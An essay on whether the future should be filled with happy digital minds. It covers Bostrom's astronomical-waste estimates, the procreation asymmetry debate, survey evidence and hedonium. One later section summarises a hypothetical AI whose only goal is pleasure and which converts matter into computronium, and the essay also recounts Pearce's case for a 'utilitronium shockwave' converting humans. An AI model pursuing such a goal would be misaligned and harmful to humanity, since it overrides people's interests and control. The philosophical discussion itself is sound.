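# Should the Future Be Filled with Happy Digital Minds?

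## Why do some longtermists want a future full of happy digital minds?

A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, so its life can go well or badly from its own point of view. It could be a simulation of a particular human brain (a whole brain emulation) or an AI system that isn't a copy of any brain. Such minds are still largely hypothetical. Philosophers debate them because a civilisation that spread through space could run more of them than there could ever be biological minds, and some think it would be an enormous loss if that never happened.

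Most people who want a future full of happy digital minds are longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It doesn't specify what counts as an improvement, which requires a view about populations. On the total view, a population is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a happy life is good in itself. Total utilitarianism adds that we should bring about the greatest sum of wellbeing. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how outcomes affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Suppose a couple could have a child who would have a good life, and they decide not to. Other things being equal, the total view implies that their decision makes the world worse, while on a person-affecting view nobody has lost anything. Much of the dispute over digital minds is the same disagreement, applied to far more lives.

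### Counting the lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper of 2003. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and Bostrom asked how many worthwhile lives that energy could have supported. The estimate rests on three rough figures:

- The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros).
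- A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating convincing surroundings for it adds little.

Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star gives 10⁵⁵ operations per second. At 10¹⁷ operations per second per mind, that is enough to run 10³⁸ humanlike minds at any one time. If each lives for about a century, then each century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents about 10³⁸ lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay prevents about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

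Bostrom also made an estimate for biological humans, for readers who doubt that minds can run on computers. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and a second's delay would still mean the loss of over ten trillion (10¹³) lives. That loss is about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the digital figure, which is why proponents turn to digital minds so quickly.

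The number that critics and admirers usually quote, 10⁵⁸, comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It is the total number of lives over the whole future, whereas the 2003 figures are rates of loss. The total covers every star that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, assuming no aliens have got there first. Pablo (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's estimate as 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ such stars, enough for about 10³⁵ biological people. For the digital case, Bostrom imagined each star surrounded by collectors that capture most of its light and use it to power computers for as long as the star shines. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the book, puts the result at 10⁸⁵ operations or more, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. That allows about 10²⁷ operations per life, which over a century is close to the rate assumed for a brain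 in 2003.

Turning this count of computations into a claim about value requires several assumptions. Minds must be able to run on computers and have experiences there. Otherwise, the digital figures drop to zero and only the biological ones remain. The lives must also be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think present lives are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to colonise a supercluster could surely provide minimally favourable conditions. It plausibly could, but Bostrom says little about whether it would.

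The argument also requires that value add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because many others are happy too, and that lives not lose value because they lie far in the future. Bostrom says the conclusion still holds if only a significant part of the good adds up in this way, or if later goods count for somewhat less. But the discount must be very small. At a steady 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would have about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a life today. Within those limits, the argument can appeal to many people besides utilitarians who care only about pleasure. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty could include those goods in the same calculation.

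### Safety or speed

Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, even if each second of delay means 10²⁹ fewer lives, because a civilisation that destroys itself loses everything. He defines an existential risk as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a single billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. No delay that anyone could realistically cause comes close to that.

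This part of the argument barely depends on digital minds. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has at least a hundred times the value of a million human lives. For that to be true, the future need only contain about 10¹⁶ lives. A steady population of eight billion people, each living a century, would reach that total on Earth in about 125 million years. So a longtermist can put safety first while doubting that computers will ever be conscious. Digital minds matter more to the question of what a civilisation that has survived should do with its resources.

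Bostrom also argued in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian gets a different answer about timing. If nobody now alive will last long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people of the time. Bostrom placed this terrible loss in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. But if there is even a 1% chance that medicine will learn to halt ageing and some living people will survive to share in the cosmic wealth, each of them might gain billions of subjective years. The person-affecting utilitarian then has strong reason both to avoid extinction and to hurry, since people who die of old age in the meantime miss out.

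In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch AI that far exceeds human abilities, considering only the interests of existing people. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which would give a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means whenever *x* is below about 97%.

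With the same figures, the two moral standards justify very different delays. Suppose the risk of death is 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. If the launch is fairly safe, each year of waiting reduces the average person's expected life by about 34 years, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point adds 14 years. That cut therefore justifies about five months of delay, whereas under the 2003 argument it justified ten million years.

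Bostrom's more elaborate models allow for safety improving over time, discounting of later years and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. In most of them, modest delays are best, often with a short pause once the technology exists but before its full release. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". These results don't overturn the earlier conclusion for total utilitarians. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the 2026 paper, still cites *Astronomical Waste* as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, which also counts people who may never exist. It sets aside both that standpoint and the moral status of digital minds. In a note at the head of the forum version, Bostrom says that he originally planned to include an impersonal analysis, but that it "might never get done".

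Häggström finds it alarming that these calculations leave out the people of the far future, since Bostrom's earlier writing helped to found longtermism by stressing their importance. Häggström also complains that the paper doesn't discuss whether humanity would consent to such a gamble. The complaint about consent seems fair. Bostrom is open that leaving out future people reflects one moral perspective among several, though readers who look only at the 97% figure could easily miss this.

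### What digital minds would add

The count of 10⁵⁸ lives is based on digital minds that are like ordinary people but need less room. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could differ from us in more important ways. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving wellbeing from resources, and argue that digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by several independent routes, so the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them.

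The simplest reason is that digital minds could be copied. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software exactly and at once, whereas a human baby takes nine months to produce and many years to raise. A population of digital minds could multiply within a fraction of a human lifetime until it ran out of energy or materials. Each mind might also need little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, or 120 times as much life for the same energy. Digital minds would need no housing or food, and they need not age or fall ill.

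Digital minds could also think faster than we do, perhaps thousands or even millions of times faster. Running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, so speed alone does little to increase the number of subjective years that a given stock of computers can support. But it lets one individual live many subjective years in a single calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this makes speed especially relevant to person-affecting views, because the benefit can go to someone who already exists.

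The more speculative routes concern how good each moment could be. Human pleasure and pain evolved because they steered our ancestors towards survival and reproduction, so boredom and satiety keep most enjoyment short. The worst pain may also be more intense than the greatest pleasure because a few moments in a fire can permanently end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating has as much at stake per second. Engineers who designed a mind from scratch could drop these limits and give it pleasures as intense as the worst human torments. Taken to its limit, this reasoning leads to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it only explains why our own range might be lopsided and gives no evidence that anyone could build a mind with a better one.

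Digital minds could also have good lives according to other theories of wellbeing. If a good life means having your preferences satisfied, a designer could create minds whose wishes are trivially easy to meet, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers wouldn't count such an odd preference, but a designer could instead give the minds ordinary wishes for love, knowledge or achievement, and a virtual world that fulfils them. If a good life consists of certain objective goods, such as achievement and friendship, digital minds might carry out longer projects or keep up more and deeper friendships than we can.

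The best size for a digital mind depends on how wellbeing grows with resource use as minds get bigger. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use, vast numbers of tiny minds would do the most good, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were optimal. So "10⁵⁸ human lives" is better read as a unit of measurement than as a forecast of which minds would exist.

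They write that, on views that count creating good lives as an important value, a future populated with super-beneficiaries would look "immensely attractive", and failing to create them would be an existential catastrophe. They don't simply endorse this, and their paper gives reasons for worry. Digital minds would be numerous because they are easy to copy, but this also makes them disposable. Competition could drive their wages down to bare subsistence, and owners might erase outdated minds to free hardware for newer editions, so that very large numbers of them would have short lives. This gives some reason to doubt the 2003 assumption that the lives would be worth having.

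Existing humans could lose out as well. If super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as the best option. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because 0.01% of such wealth would still be many times what humanity owns today. They admit that keeping to this division would be harder than devising it, because one party would vastly outnumber and outpace the other.

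### How many there may be soon

Estimates for the coming decades are far smaller than the cosmic ones. Derek Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, finds that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. One of its two methods relies on guesses about how many people will adopt each possible use, such as virtual friends, therapists and office workers. It gives a median of about 4.8 million digital minds for 2030, with an upper end of about 2.3 billion. The other method projects the supply of AI chips and assumes that a small share will run digital minds. Its optimistic version reaches about 284 billion by 2050, which is smaller than 10⁵⁸ by a factor of more than 10⁴⁶.

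Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ is a total over billions of years, while Shiller estimates populations year by year. Shiller also uses "digital mind" more loosely than the definition given above, counting any system that shows enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and general intelligence. Shiller chose traits that people can check, does not require consciousness, and leaves open whether such systems feel anything. A survey of experts, by contrast, asked about the welfare of conscious digital minds. If one model running on one cluster of chips played a hundred virtual friends, Shiller would count a hundred minds. If only the underlying model could have experiences, the number of conscious minds would be far lower, and if no such system has any, it would be zero.

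Bostrom and Shiller differ more deeply over what limits the number of digital minds. In Bostrom's arithmetic the limit is computing power, because the imagined civilisation uses all of it to create lives. Shiller expects computing power to be plentiful for most purposes and thinks the number of digital minds will depend on how many people want them. He expects companies to build them as companions, secretaries or characters in games, and a typical virtual friend might run for six hours a week. Large populations of apparent minds would then arrive without anyone having set out to create happy ones, and whether their lives go well would be a side effect of product design.

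### Does "improving" the future mean filling it?

In *A Harmful Idea*, the philosopher Émile Torres objects that longtermists present their view as ordinary concern for future generations, like the belief that we shouldn't leave our nuclear waste to people living 5,000 years from now. The stronger versions make a quite different claim, that 10⁴⁵ digital people ought to exist in the Milky Way. On Torres's reading of these versions, "improving" the world means creating as many such people as possible, and people matter only as interchangeable containers of value.

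Torres illustrates the point with two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will go off in a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy creates a technology that will prevent a million births a thousand years from now. If the same amount of wellbeing is lost in each case, the two acts are equally bad on a view that adds up wellbeing regardless of whose it is. Torres finds this absurd, along with any view on which a best friend's death is as bad as the non-existence of a stranger who was never conceived.

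Torres was replying to Avital Balwit, whose *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* had defended longtermism against two earlier essays by Torres. Balwit argues that longtermists need not be utilitarians of any kind, and that Torres treats one route to longtermism as the only one. Balwit isn't a utilitarian and writes that Bostrom isn't either; Bostrom's famous line about making existential risk the top four priorities begins "For standard utilitarians". Some longtermists would welcome huge numbers of digital people, while others would prefer a peaceful humanity that stays in its bodies and on Earth for the next billion years. Balwit sees the common aim as avoiding extinction and any irreversible choice that would stop later generations from deciding such things for themselves.

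Torres replies in *A Harmful Idea* that the target was always the position Bostrom and others set out, whatever they privately believe, and that total utilitarianism drives the argument from astronomical waste. Torres has a point, but Balwit is also right that longtermism doesn't depend on total utilitarianism, although Hayden Wilkinson's *How to neglect the long term* lists many critics who have suggested that rejecting utilitarianism or the total view is enough to refute it. Someone who cares only about preventing miserable lives could be a committed longtermist and want far fewer digital minds. "As many as possible" is also inexact even for the total view, on which a smaller population is better if its total wellbeing is greater.

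But the case for filling the future with digital minds does need the premise that Torres attacks, or something near it, and so does part of Balwit's own defence of longtermism. Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth became sterile, and says this would be bad beyond the grief of the living, because nobody would be around to hear music or laugh at a joke. This counts the absence of good lives as a loss, even though nobody exists to suffer it. William MacAskill defends the same idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Unless some version of it is true, the 10⁵⁸ lives that never begin are no loss.

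## Is it good to create a happy digital mind that would otherwise not exist?

MacAskill discusses this premise in "Is It Good to Make Happy People?", the eighth chapter of his book. The chapter is about people in general, but its reasoning also applies to digital minds. If it is good to create a happy human being, and a digital mind can be just as happy, it would be odd to say that creating the digital mind does no good.

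MacAskill argues against the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this intuition in 1973 by saying that it is morally good to make people happy but morally neutral to make happy people. If that is right, the empty galaxies Bostrom describes are not a tragedy.

### The case against neutrality

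Almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live briefly and in constant pain, even though no existing person would be better off if the child were not conceived. MacAskill asks why the wellbeing of possible people should count in this case but not when the life would be a flourishing one. He thinks that any argument against creating the miserable life "would also be a good argument" for creating the flourishing one.

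Jake Earl's *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2017) turns this challenge into a dilemma and then tries to escape it. If the wellbeing of people who may never exist gives us moral reasons, we have a reason to create happy people. If it doesn't, we have no reason to avoid creating miserable ones.

MacAskill also appeals to our reactions to particular lives. He imagines children who are happy now going on to lives full of love and accomplishment, and finds it intuitive that the world is at least a little better for their existence. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, goes further and says he has no intuition of neutrality at all. He thinks that creating someone who will live a wonderful life does something significant and worthwhile for that person.

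In *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Magnus Vinding (2022) points out that the example of the children is ambiguous. They already exist and have hopes that an early death would frustrate, so a defender of neutrality can agree that it is good for their happiness to continue. The dispute is over whether creating them was good. Vinding also rejects the claim about "any argument", on the grounds that suffering is a problem for whoever experiences it, while absent happiness might be a problem only if someone exists to miss it. That would be a reason against creating miserable lives but not a reason for creating happy ones.

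A reader objected that this merely restates the view MacAskill was attacking. Vinding replied that we would rush an ambulance to someone in agony, but wouldn't rush to give happy people a pill to make them even happier. The reader has a point, because the ambulance case shows only that relieving agony is more urgent than adding happiness, and adding happiness could still be worth something.

MacAskill's broadest argument is that if adding people is always neutral, we have no reason to prefer a cooler planet to a hotter one for the sake of its future inhabitants. A small change in when a couple conceives means a different child is born, so almost any large policy eventually changes who exists. If a government cuts carbon emissions, the people alive in a few centuries will be different individuals from those who would have lived on a hotter planet.

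In his review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*, Michael Plant (2023) thinks the same fact causes trouble for MacAskill. One of the book's three premises is that we can make future people's lives go better. But a policy that leads to a happier Bob existing instead of Angela doesn't improve anybody's life. On the total view, the outcome can still be better for the world, but Plant objects that MacAskill presents the premises as uncontroversial when they may depend on a disputed theory that MacAskill defends in about four pages.

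### Reasons that depend on someone existing

Narveson noticed in 1967 that people tend to treat happy and miserable lives differently. Philosophers now call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014), Johann Frick tries to explain why both halves are true. He thinks philosophers have struggled to do this because they treat wellbeing as something to promote, so that more of it is always better. He argues instead that we have reasons to give people wellbeing only if they exist.

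The duty to keep our promises gives us no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them, but it does give us a reason not to make promises we can't keep. Likewise, if we create someone, we must make that person's life go well. We can satisfy this requirement by creating a person whose life goes well or by creating nobody. If the only life we could create would be miserable, we can satisfy it only by creating nobody.

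This blocks the argument from lost future lives at its first step. A civilisation that never settles other star systems violates no requirement, just as someone who makes no promises breaks no promise. Frick adds that if we are going to create someone, we should prefer the person whose life would go better. A company about to run a million virtual companions would therefore have reason to make them happy, but no reason to run two million. Frick also argues that the asymmetry is compatible with concern for humanity's long-term survival, and considers the idea that humanity has value in its own right. That could justify keeping a civilisation going without making it as populous as physics allows.

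Everyday practice seems to support Frick's view. The philosopher John Broome argued against neutrality for almost fifteen years, though he admits he still finds it attractive. He observes that when we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people saved but ignore all their descendants, whose combined wellbeing would usually be much larger. Earl adds that if the happiness a life would contain could oblige us to create it, people might sometimes do wrong by remaining childless, or have to create a new person rather than relieve an existing person's suffering.

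But our intuitions about parenthood are influenced by pregnancy, expense and decades of care, and digital minds might require none of these. Matthew Adelstein's *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* (2024) quotes a case from the philosopher Theron Pummer in which pushing a button would create billions of happy people on lush planets without making anyone worse off. Pummer thought it would be wrong not to push the button, though he has since defended the asymmetry. His case is more like Bostrom's than a couple's decision about having children is, and neutrality seems much less obvious in it.

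### Better, worse or neither

Creating a mildly good life and creating an excellent life can't both be exactly as good as creating nobody. If they were, creating one would be exactly as good as creating the other, which is absurd. MacAskill gives the example of parents who could conceive now and have a child who will suffer from migraines, or wait and have a different child who won't. Waiting is clearly better, but it couldn't be if having either child were exactly as good as having neither.

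To resolve this, Broome tentatively suggested in 2005 that creating a happy person may be incommensurate with creating nobody, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. For comparison, a career in law may be neither better nor worse than one in music, and a slightly higher salary would improve the legal career without necessarily making it better than the musical one. In the same way, an excellent life can be better than a mildly good one while neither is better than no life. Frick's conditional reasons likewise imply that MacAskill's parents needn't have a child, but should wait if they are going to have one.

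The asymmetry also seems to condemn any large future. Among trillions of digital minds, some would surely be miserable, through accident, neglect or malice. If their lives count against that future and the happy lives count for nothing, the whole looks worse than an empty universe. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that this doesn't follow. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper explains the argument with three populations, where the numbers stand for each person's wellbeing:

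| Population | Poppy | Diego | Eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

B differs from A only by adding two good lives, so on Broome's suggestion it is incommensurate with A. C seems better than B, because Eva gains four units and Diego loses only two. If C were worse than A, because it adds one bad life and one good life that doesn't count, then B, which is worse than C, would also be worse than A. But B adds only good lives, so it can't be worse than A. So C isn't worse than A either, despite Diego's bad life.

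Broome called this "greedy neutrality", because the neutral addition swallows up the bad one. He found it so hard to believe that he gave up the asymmetry, whereas Mogensen thinks defenders of the asymmetry can accept it. Diego's life is only slightly worse than nothing, so the example doesn't show that happy lives could neutralise lives of torture. Even where the argument works, a galaxy of mostly happy minds is no better than an empty one.

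### The sequence argument

Adelstein's own argument against the asymmetry uses three buttons:

1. The first button creates a happy person who will live for 70 years. It also gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life.
2. The second button, which works only after the first, lets the new person live to 90. It also cancels the stranger's extra year.
3. The third button has the same effects as pressing the first and then the second.

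It seems right to press the first button, because the stranger gains and nobody loses. Once the new person is certain to exist, it seems right to press the second too, because twenty years for one person matter more than one year for another. Adelstein argues that if the first two buttons are worth pressing, so is the third. But the third button only creates a happy person who lives to 90, which, under the asymmetry, we have no reason to do.

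Someone who accepts Broome's idea could resist the first step. If creating someone is incommensurate with creating nobody, a small bonus for a stranger might not make creating that person worthwhile. Adelstein replies that a large enough bonus surely would, such as 70 more happy years for the stranger. The second button could then cancel those years and give the new person an extra 300.

This fails only if there is a ceiling on how well a life can go. Suppose the ceiling is 100,000 units of wellbeing, creating a person is worthwhile only if existing people gain 50,000, and we should cancel that gain only for a benefit four times as large. The new person would need at least 200,000 units, which is above the ceiling. But it is awkward to assume a ceiling here, since digital minds might live for millions of subjective years.

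Another reply is that if we know we will press the second button, we know the stranger will never receive the extra year, so we have no reason to press the first. Adelstein considers this reasoning irrational because we would be refusing a good option on the grounds that it will lead to another good option. We would also be hoping that, if we did press the first button, we would later fail to do what we should.

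Looking ahead may be less strange than Adelstein thinks, because we seem to do it with promises. If making a promise would earn a stranger a pound, and keeping it would lose the stranger that pound and benefit nobody, then making the promise looks worthwhile, and once we have made it, we should keep it. Yet nobody would conclude that we have reason to make and keep pointless promises. Frick also rejects one version of the principle that adding an option shouldn't change how the other options compare. The sequence argument shows that defenders of the asymmetry must accept some unwelcome claims, but someone convinced by the analogy with promises already accepts many of them.

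### Counting new lives for less

A middle position is that creating happy lives is good but counts for less than helping people who already exist. Frick describes a weak version of the asymmetry along these lines. This view explains why having another child would not make up for letting an existing child drown. In *Puzzles for Everyone*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that neutrality makes the prospect of utopia no better than that of a lifeless rock. The middle position avoids this objection.

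Giving new lives less weight than existing ones is an attractive compromise for ordinary decisions, but it does little to weaken an argument that starts from 10⁵⁸ lives. If each new life had a millionth of the weight of an existing one, the new lives would together count for as much as 10⁵² existing lives. The conclusion would change only if the weight were almost unimaginably small or if there were a limit on how much value extra lives can add.

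### Many small lives

Without such a limit, we reach the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent lives. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each have a total wellbeing of one trillion. On the total view, any population of more than a hundred trillion people with a wellbeing of 0.01 each would be better.

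MacAskill accepts the repugnant conclusion as a drawback of the total view. He and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that a theory should not be rejected solely because it implies this conclusion. Plant worries that readers will mistake the statement for a consensus, when many philosophers still reject the total view outright. Digital minds also make the conclusion less hypothetical, because the same computers could run a few rich lives or a great many meager ones. Shulman and Bostrom leave open which would produce more wellbeing.

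MacAskill doesn't know which theory of population ethics is correct, so he gives weight to several, following work by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord. This leads him to a view with a "low but positive critical level" of lifetime wellbeing. A new life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds that level, and subtracts value if it falls below.

As a simplified example, suppose we think the total view and a critical-level view with a level of 10 are equally likely to be true. A new life with wellbeing *w* is worth *w* on the first view and *w* − 10 on the second, so on average it is worth *w* − 5. We would then act as if the critical level were 5.

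Plant says that a low critical level makes the view practically identical to the total view. That is true for human lives. If one unit is the wellbeing in one pleasant hour, a long and happy human life might contain hundreds of thousands of units, and subtracting five makes no practical difference. But digital lives could be very short. Suppose someone runs a billion digital minds for one pleasant hour each and then deletes them, so that each has a lifetime wellbeing of 1:

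- On the total view, the result is 1 billion × 1 = +1 billion.
- With a critical level of 5, it is 1 billion × (1 − 5) = −4 billion.

If the same computing power ran a single mind for a billion pleasant hours, or about 114,000 years, the two views would differ by only five units. So a critical-level view favours a few long lives over many short ones. Its results also depend heavily on how we count minds. If someone restarted a mind every hour from its saved memories, we would need to know whether that was one life or many.

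Critical-level views also have an ugly implication, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. Creating a miserable person can be better than creating several mildly happy ones. If the critical level is 5, adding ten people with a wellbeing of 3 each subtracts 20 from the total value, while adding one person with a wellbeing of −10 subtracts only 15.

Vinding objects that MacAskill's appeal to moral uncertainty seems to ignore asymmetric views. Suppose we split our confidence equally between the total view and an asymmetric view that gives miserable lives their full negative value but happy lives no value. On average, happy lives would then count for half as much as they do on the total view, while miserable lives would still count in full. Creating happy lives would therefore still be good. We would conclude otherwise only if we had considerable confidence in a stronger view, on which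 the suffering within a happy life counts against creating it and the happiness counts for nothing.

### What people say when asked

MacAskill cites survey evidence that people judge the creation of happy and unhappy lives symmetrically. It comes from Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, who ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Vinding accepts that MacAskill describes one question accurately, but argues that the findings as a whole suggest an asymmetry. The table gives three of the published experiments and two pilot studies:

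| Question | Participants | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much better or worse is a world of a million neutral people with one more person, either extremely happy or extremely unhappy? (1 = much worse, 7 = much better) | 157 | 5.06 if happy, 3.08 if unhappy |
| What share of happiness, like falling in love, makes a world positive overall if the rest is like torture? | 474 | About 75%, or 3 to 1 |
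| What share is enough if the happiness and suffering are mild and equally intense? | 278 | About 61%, or 1.5 to 1 |
| Pilot: how many happy people must a new world contain before you would create it along with 10 who suffer? | 172 | Median of 100 to 1 |
| Pilot: how good or bad is it to push a button on a magical machine that creates a happy or an unhappy adult? (1 = extremely bad, 7 = extremely good) | 101 | 4.4 if happy, 1.4 if unhappy |

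In the first experiment, the two ratings are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, and a follow-up with 369 people found the same symmetry. The third experiment is the best evidence that people give suffering more moral weight, because participants had accepted that an hour of happiness and an hour of suffering would cancel out for the people who felt them. The most common answer was still 51%, which means many participants weighed happiness and suffering equally.

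David Althaus, who co-wrote the study, replied to Vinding with a warning against strong inferences from a single study, because wording changes that shouldn't matter sometimes changed the results a lot. When participants in another pilot were asked how many times more happy people than unhappy people a world would need, the median answer was 8.5, compared with 3 to 4 under the usual wording. Althaus attributes the lopsided ratings in the last pilot mainly to the magical machine and the button.

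David Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the research, reports a further worry that the apparent asymmetry might be an effect of the question's wording. The experimenters asked what share of happy people would make a world positive overall, and asking what share would make it negative might have revealed such an effect. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears found that nearly three-quarters of participants thought both a future child's happiness and its suffering were relevant to a couple's decision, but Jonas Aaron's *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022) argues that confounding factors invalidate the study.

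The magical machine is the closest of these cases to switching on a digital mind, and participants thought using it to create a happy person was only slightly better than neutral. Caviola and colleagues also asked 789 people to choose between civilisations of different sizes. When everyone was happy, participants preferred ten thousand inhabitants to one thousand, but they preferred one billion to ten billion. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, although the researchers had told them that there were plenty of planets and no overpopulation.

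## Should the future be built to hold as much pleasure as possible?

A civilisation that wanted as much happiness as possible might build something very different from the happy digital minds philosophers usually picture, which are people with friends, plans and memories who live on computers.

The argument for filling the future with as much pleasure as possible combines total utilitarianism with hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Together they imply that the value of a universe is its total pleasure minus its total suffering. Matter and energy are limited, so the best future is the one that gets the most pleasure out of each unit. If one arrangement of matter, called hedonium, does this better than any other, we should copy it everywhere we can reach. "Utilitronium" is a broader term for matter arranged to produce whatever someone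 considers valuable, so for a hedonist it means the same thing as hedonium.

### Where the words come from

The EA Forum's *Hedonium*, an encyclopedia entry, credits the word to Carl Shulman's essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which paired it with "dolorium", matter arranged to produce as much pain as possible. The essay made "hedonium" better known, but the word is older. In June 2010 a contributor to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, noted that "hedonium" already redirected to the page on utilitronium. The first version of that page (2010), created two days earlier, mentions that the concept had come up in comments on the site. It also links to "utilitronium shockwave", so that phrase is at least as old. It is unclear who coined either term.

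A utilitronium shockwave would convert all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, spreading from its starting point at nearly the speed of light. The philosopher David Pearce used the phrase in social media posts in 2012 and 2013, and his *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) explains why a classical utilitarian seems obliged to launch one. Self-replicating probes would carry the process from galaxy to galaxy, converting humans and other animals along with everything else. The obligation would hold even though the technology may be millennia away, because a utilitarian shouldn't value pleasure less for coming later. Pearce argues that those who care only about ending suffering could stop once nobody suffered, whereas a classical utilitarian would have to go on and convert the happy survivors, although people often see the first group as the danger to humanity.

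Even a strict hedonist might not want perfect hedonium everywhere. In *The potatium shockwave* (2019), the economist Philip Trammell points out that each further improvement to an experience may take more resources than the last. Robots that could either perfect one planet or move on to the next might then produce more pleasure by spreading mediocre experiences widely. If time is finite, new territory eventually adds less pleasure, and it makes sense to improve each planet further. This argument affects how far to improve each experience, but it gives no reason to create anything like a human life.

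### Minds with everything else removed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. It turns matter into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and uses this to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To fit in more of them, it leaves out everything that pleasure doesn't need. It might keep only the reward circuits and drop memory, perception, language and planning. It might simulate the reward circuits coarsely, without the finer workings of the neurons. It might also look up stored answers to repeated calculations and have many minds share most of their machinery.

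A future built to hold as much pleasure as possible might contain nobody who feels it. The AI would keep only what its definition of pleasure requires, so if the definition is wrong, it could remove the experience itself while trying to use fewer resources. It might replace a calculation with a stored answer, which gives the same output, but it is doubtful that looking up an answer feels like anything. If it made a million minds share nearly all their machinery, they might be one mind counted a million times. Hedonists should fear losing the experience as much as anyone, since unfeeling computers have no pleasure. Asking the minds wouldn't help, because a mind without language or memory can't report what it feels.

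The other worry is that these minds, even if their bliss is real, would have no friends, learn nothing and never finish anything they set out to do. Better science of consciousness can't settle whether that matters. A hedonist thinks these minds would lack nothing of value, while someone who values friendship or understanding for its own sake thinks they would lack almost everything of value.

Pearce suggests that undifferentiated bliss doesn't appeal to most people because they expect to lose themselves in it and feel that it "wouldn't be me". He replies that people don't complain of losing their sense of self during an orgasm, and mostly wish it lasted longer. If a far more intense pleasure were available indefinitely, he asks, why would anyone want it to stop? This is a fair challenge to people who recoil from hedonium without being able to say why. But people who wish such moments lasted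 longer usually want them as part of a life that also contains other things, so the comparison doesn't show that they would give up everything else.

### Happy lives and happy moments

Bostrom's 2003 paper treats creating as many worthwhile lives as possible as roughly the same aim as creating as much wellbeing as possible. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that for a hedonist these aims coincide only because of our present technology. Only creatures with lives can feel pleasure now, so we have to improve lives to increase pleasure. With enough computing power, we could simulate the moment someone's marriage proposal is accepted and run it on a loop, without the relationship that led up to it. The most efficient source of pleasure might even be a butterfly's experience of sipping nectar, repeated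 an astronomical number of times.

Companionship might be one of the first things left out of a future built to hold as much pleasure as possible, because it takes extra computing power. Simulated people who know each other need mental models of each other, and a hundred people who all interact form 4,950 pairs. If designers can make isolated people just as happy, a hedonist should prefer them and use the computing power saved to simulate more of them.

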